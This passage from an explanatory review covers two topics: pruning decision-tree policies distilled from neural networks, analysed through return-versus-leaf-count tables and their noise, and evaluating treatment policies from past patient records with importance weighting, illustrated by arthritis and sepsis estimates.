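The method records every accepted cut and its measured effect, so a reader can see which branches were removed and how much performance was lost. On most tasks, it kept a higher return at a given tree size than the two methods that never run the tree. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it reduced the tree to six leaves with no loss of performance.

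Their results for landing a spacecraft with continuous engine control show why a curve should be read carefully. The network they copied scores about 262, and a score of 200 counts as solving the task.

| Leaves | Return | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 120 | 154.6 | 146.3 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves scores 52 more than the tree with 120, so pruning can pass through poor trees on the way to a better one. A designer who stopped at the first sharp drop would have missed the better tree. A cap of 120 leaves would also allow the 32-leaf tree, so the dip doesn't measure how much that cap lowers the best achievable score.

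The figures are also noisy. If each average comes from 100 runs and the spread is a standard deviation, the difference of 52 is about three standard errors and probably real, but the difference between 33 and 32 leaves is less than one. A 32-leaf tree chosen as the best of many could easily score below 200 in a retest. According to the introduction, each cut has to pass a "non-inferiority test", but the rule only compares an average with a threshold, without allowing for noise.

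Some of the loss occurs before any pruning. On a simulated running robot, the network scored 8,898 and its first tree scored 5,023. On a walking robot, the scores were 3,917 and 1,815. The paper suggests that 1,024 leaves were too few for these tasks, but it doesn't test larger trees or search directly for better ones, so the copying method could also be responsible. On the version of the landing task with fixed engine commands, the tree scored 233 and its teacher 149, so a comparison with the teacher alone would have made the tree look better than it was.

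Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that leaf counts may not match what people find readable, and they call for user studies. They don't report repeating the process with several teacher networks per task, which would show how much each curve depends on the choice of teacher.

### Testing a new policy on old patient records

All these tests require the designer to run the policy. A hospital can't try hundreds of treatment rules on patients, so researchers often use records of past treatment instead. The records contain outcomes only for the treatments that doctors gave.

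The usual solution is to give more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. If μ is the doctors' past policy and π is the new one, each patient's outcome gets the weight

w = product over all decisions t of π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) and μ(aₜ | sₜ) are the chances that each policy would choose the recorded treatment. If π is deterministic, a patient whose doctors departed from it even once gets a weight of zero.

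Suppose treatment involves five decisions. If doctors agree with the new policy 80% of the time at each decision, about a third of patients receive treatment that matches it at all five. If they agree 20% of the time, only one patient in 3,125 does, so a hospital with 10,000 records would have about three such patients.

The effective sample size measures this loss of information:

n = (Σw)² / Σw²

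If 100 patients have equal weights, n is 100. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the others each have a weight of 1, n is about 4, and the estimate depends mostly on that patient.

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. It estimates how well several policies would treat rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For arthritis, a higher score means less active disease. For sepsis, survival scores 100 and death −100.

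| Policy | Arthritis score | Effective patients | Sepsis score | Effective patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment for similar patients | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 5.3 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment gets the highest score in both columns. For sepsis, its score of 97.9 would mean that about 99% of patients survive, compared with 86% under current practice. This estimate isn't credible because, with 25 possible treatments and up to six decisions, a patient who happened to receive several rare treatments gets an enormous weight. Most patients in the data survived, so the one or two who dominate the estimate probably did too.

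The score for deep Q-learning is based on just as little evidence, so we can't tell from these records whether its policy is good or terrible.

Matsson and colleagues avoid this by staying close to what doctors already do. They fit decision trees to past treatment decisions to group similar patients, then recommend the most common treatment in each group. The policy is readable because it is a tree, and the records contain many patients who received the treatment it recommends. For arthritis, its estimated advantage over current practice is clearly larger than the variation between repeated splits of the data, but for sepsis it is small compared with that variation.

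Even with a large effective sample, the weights are valid only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave a strong drug mainly to patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the drug will seem worse than it is. If the model of past practice is a small tree, doctors can more easily check which facts it uses and point out what is missing, but the tree can't supply the missing data.

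Other methods build a model of how patients respond and run the new policy in it. This avoids the extreme weights, but the model's predictions are guesses in situations that the records rarely cover. The Montefiore study had to evaluate its triage rules this way. Its records contain no refusals, so no weighting could estimate what happens to a patient who is refused a ventilator.

A short rule that standardises common practice is fairly easy to evaluate from records. But records contain few precedents for a rule that follows a new strategy, such as withdrawing ventilators much earlier or treating stroke survivors very differently, even if the rule is easy to read. Testing such a rule requires a simulation whose assumptions doctors accept, or a careful trial.
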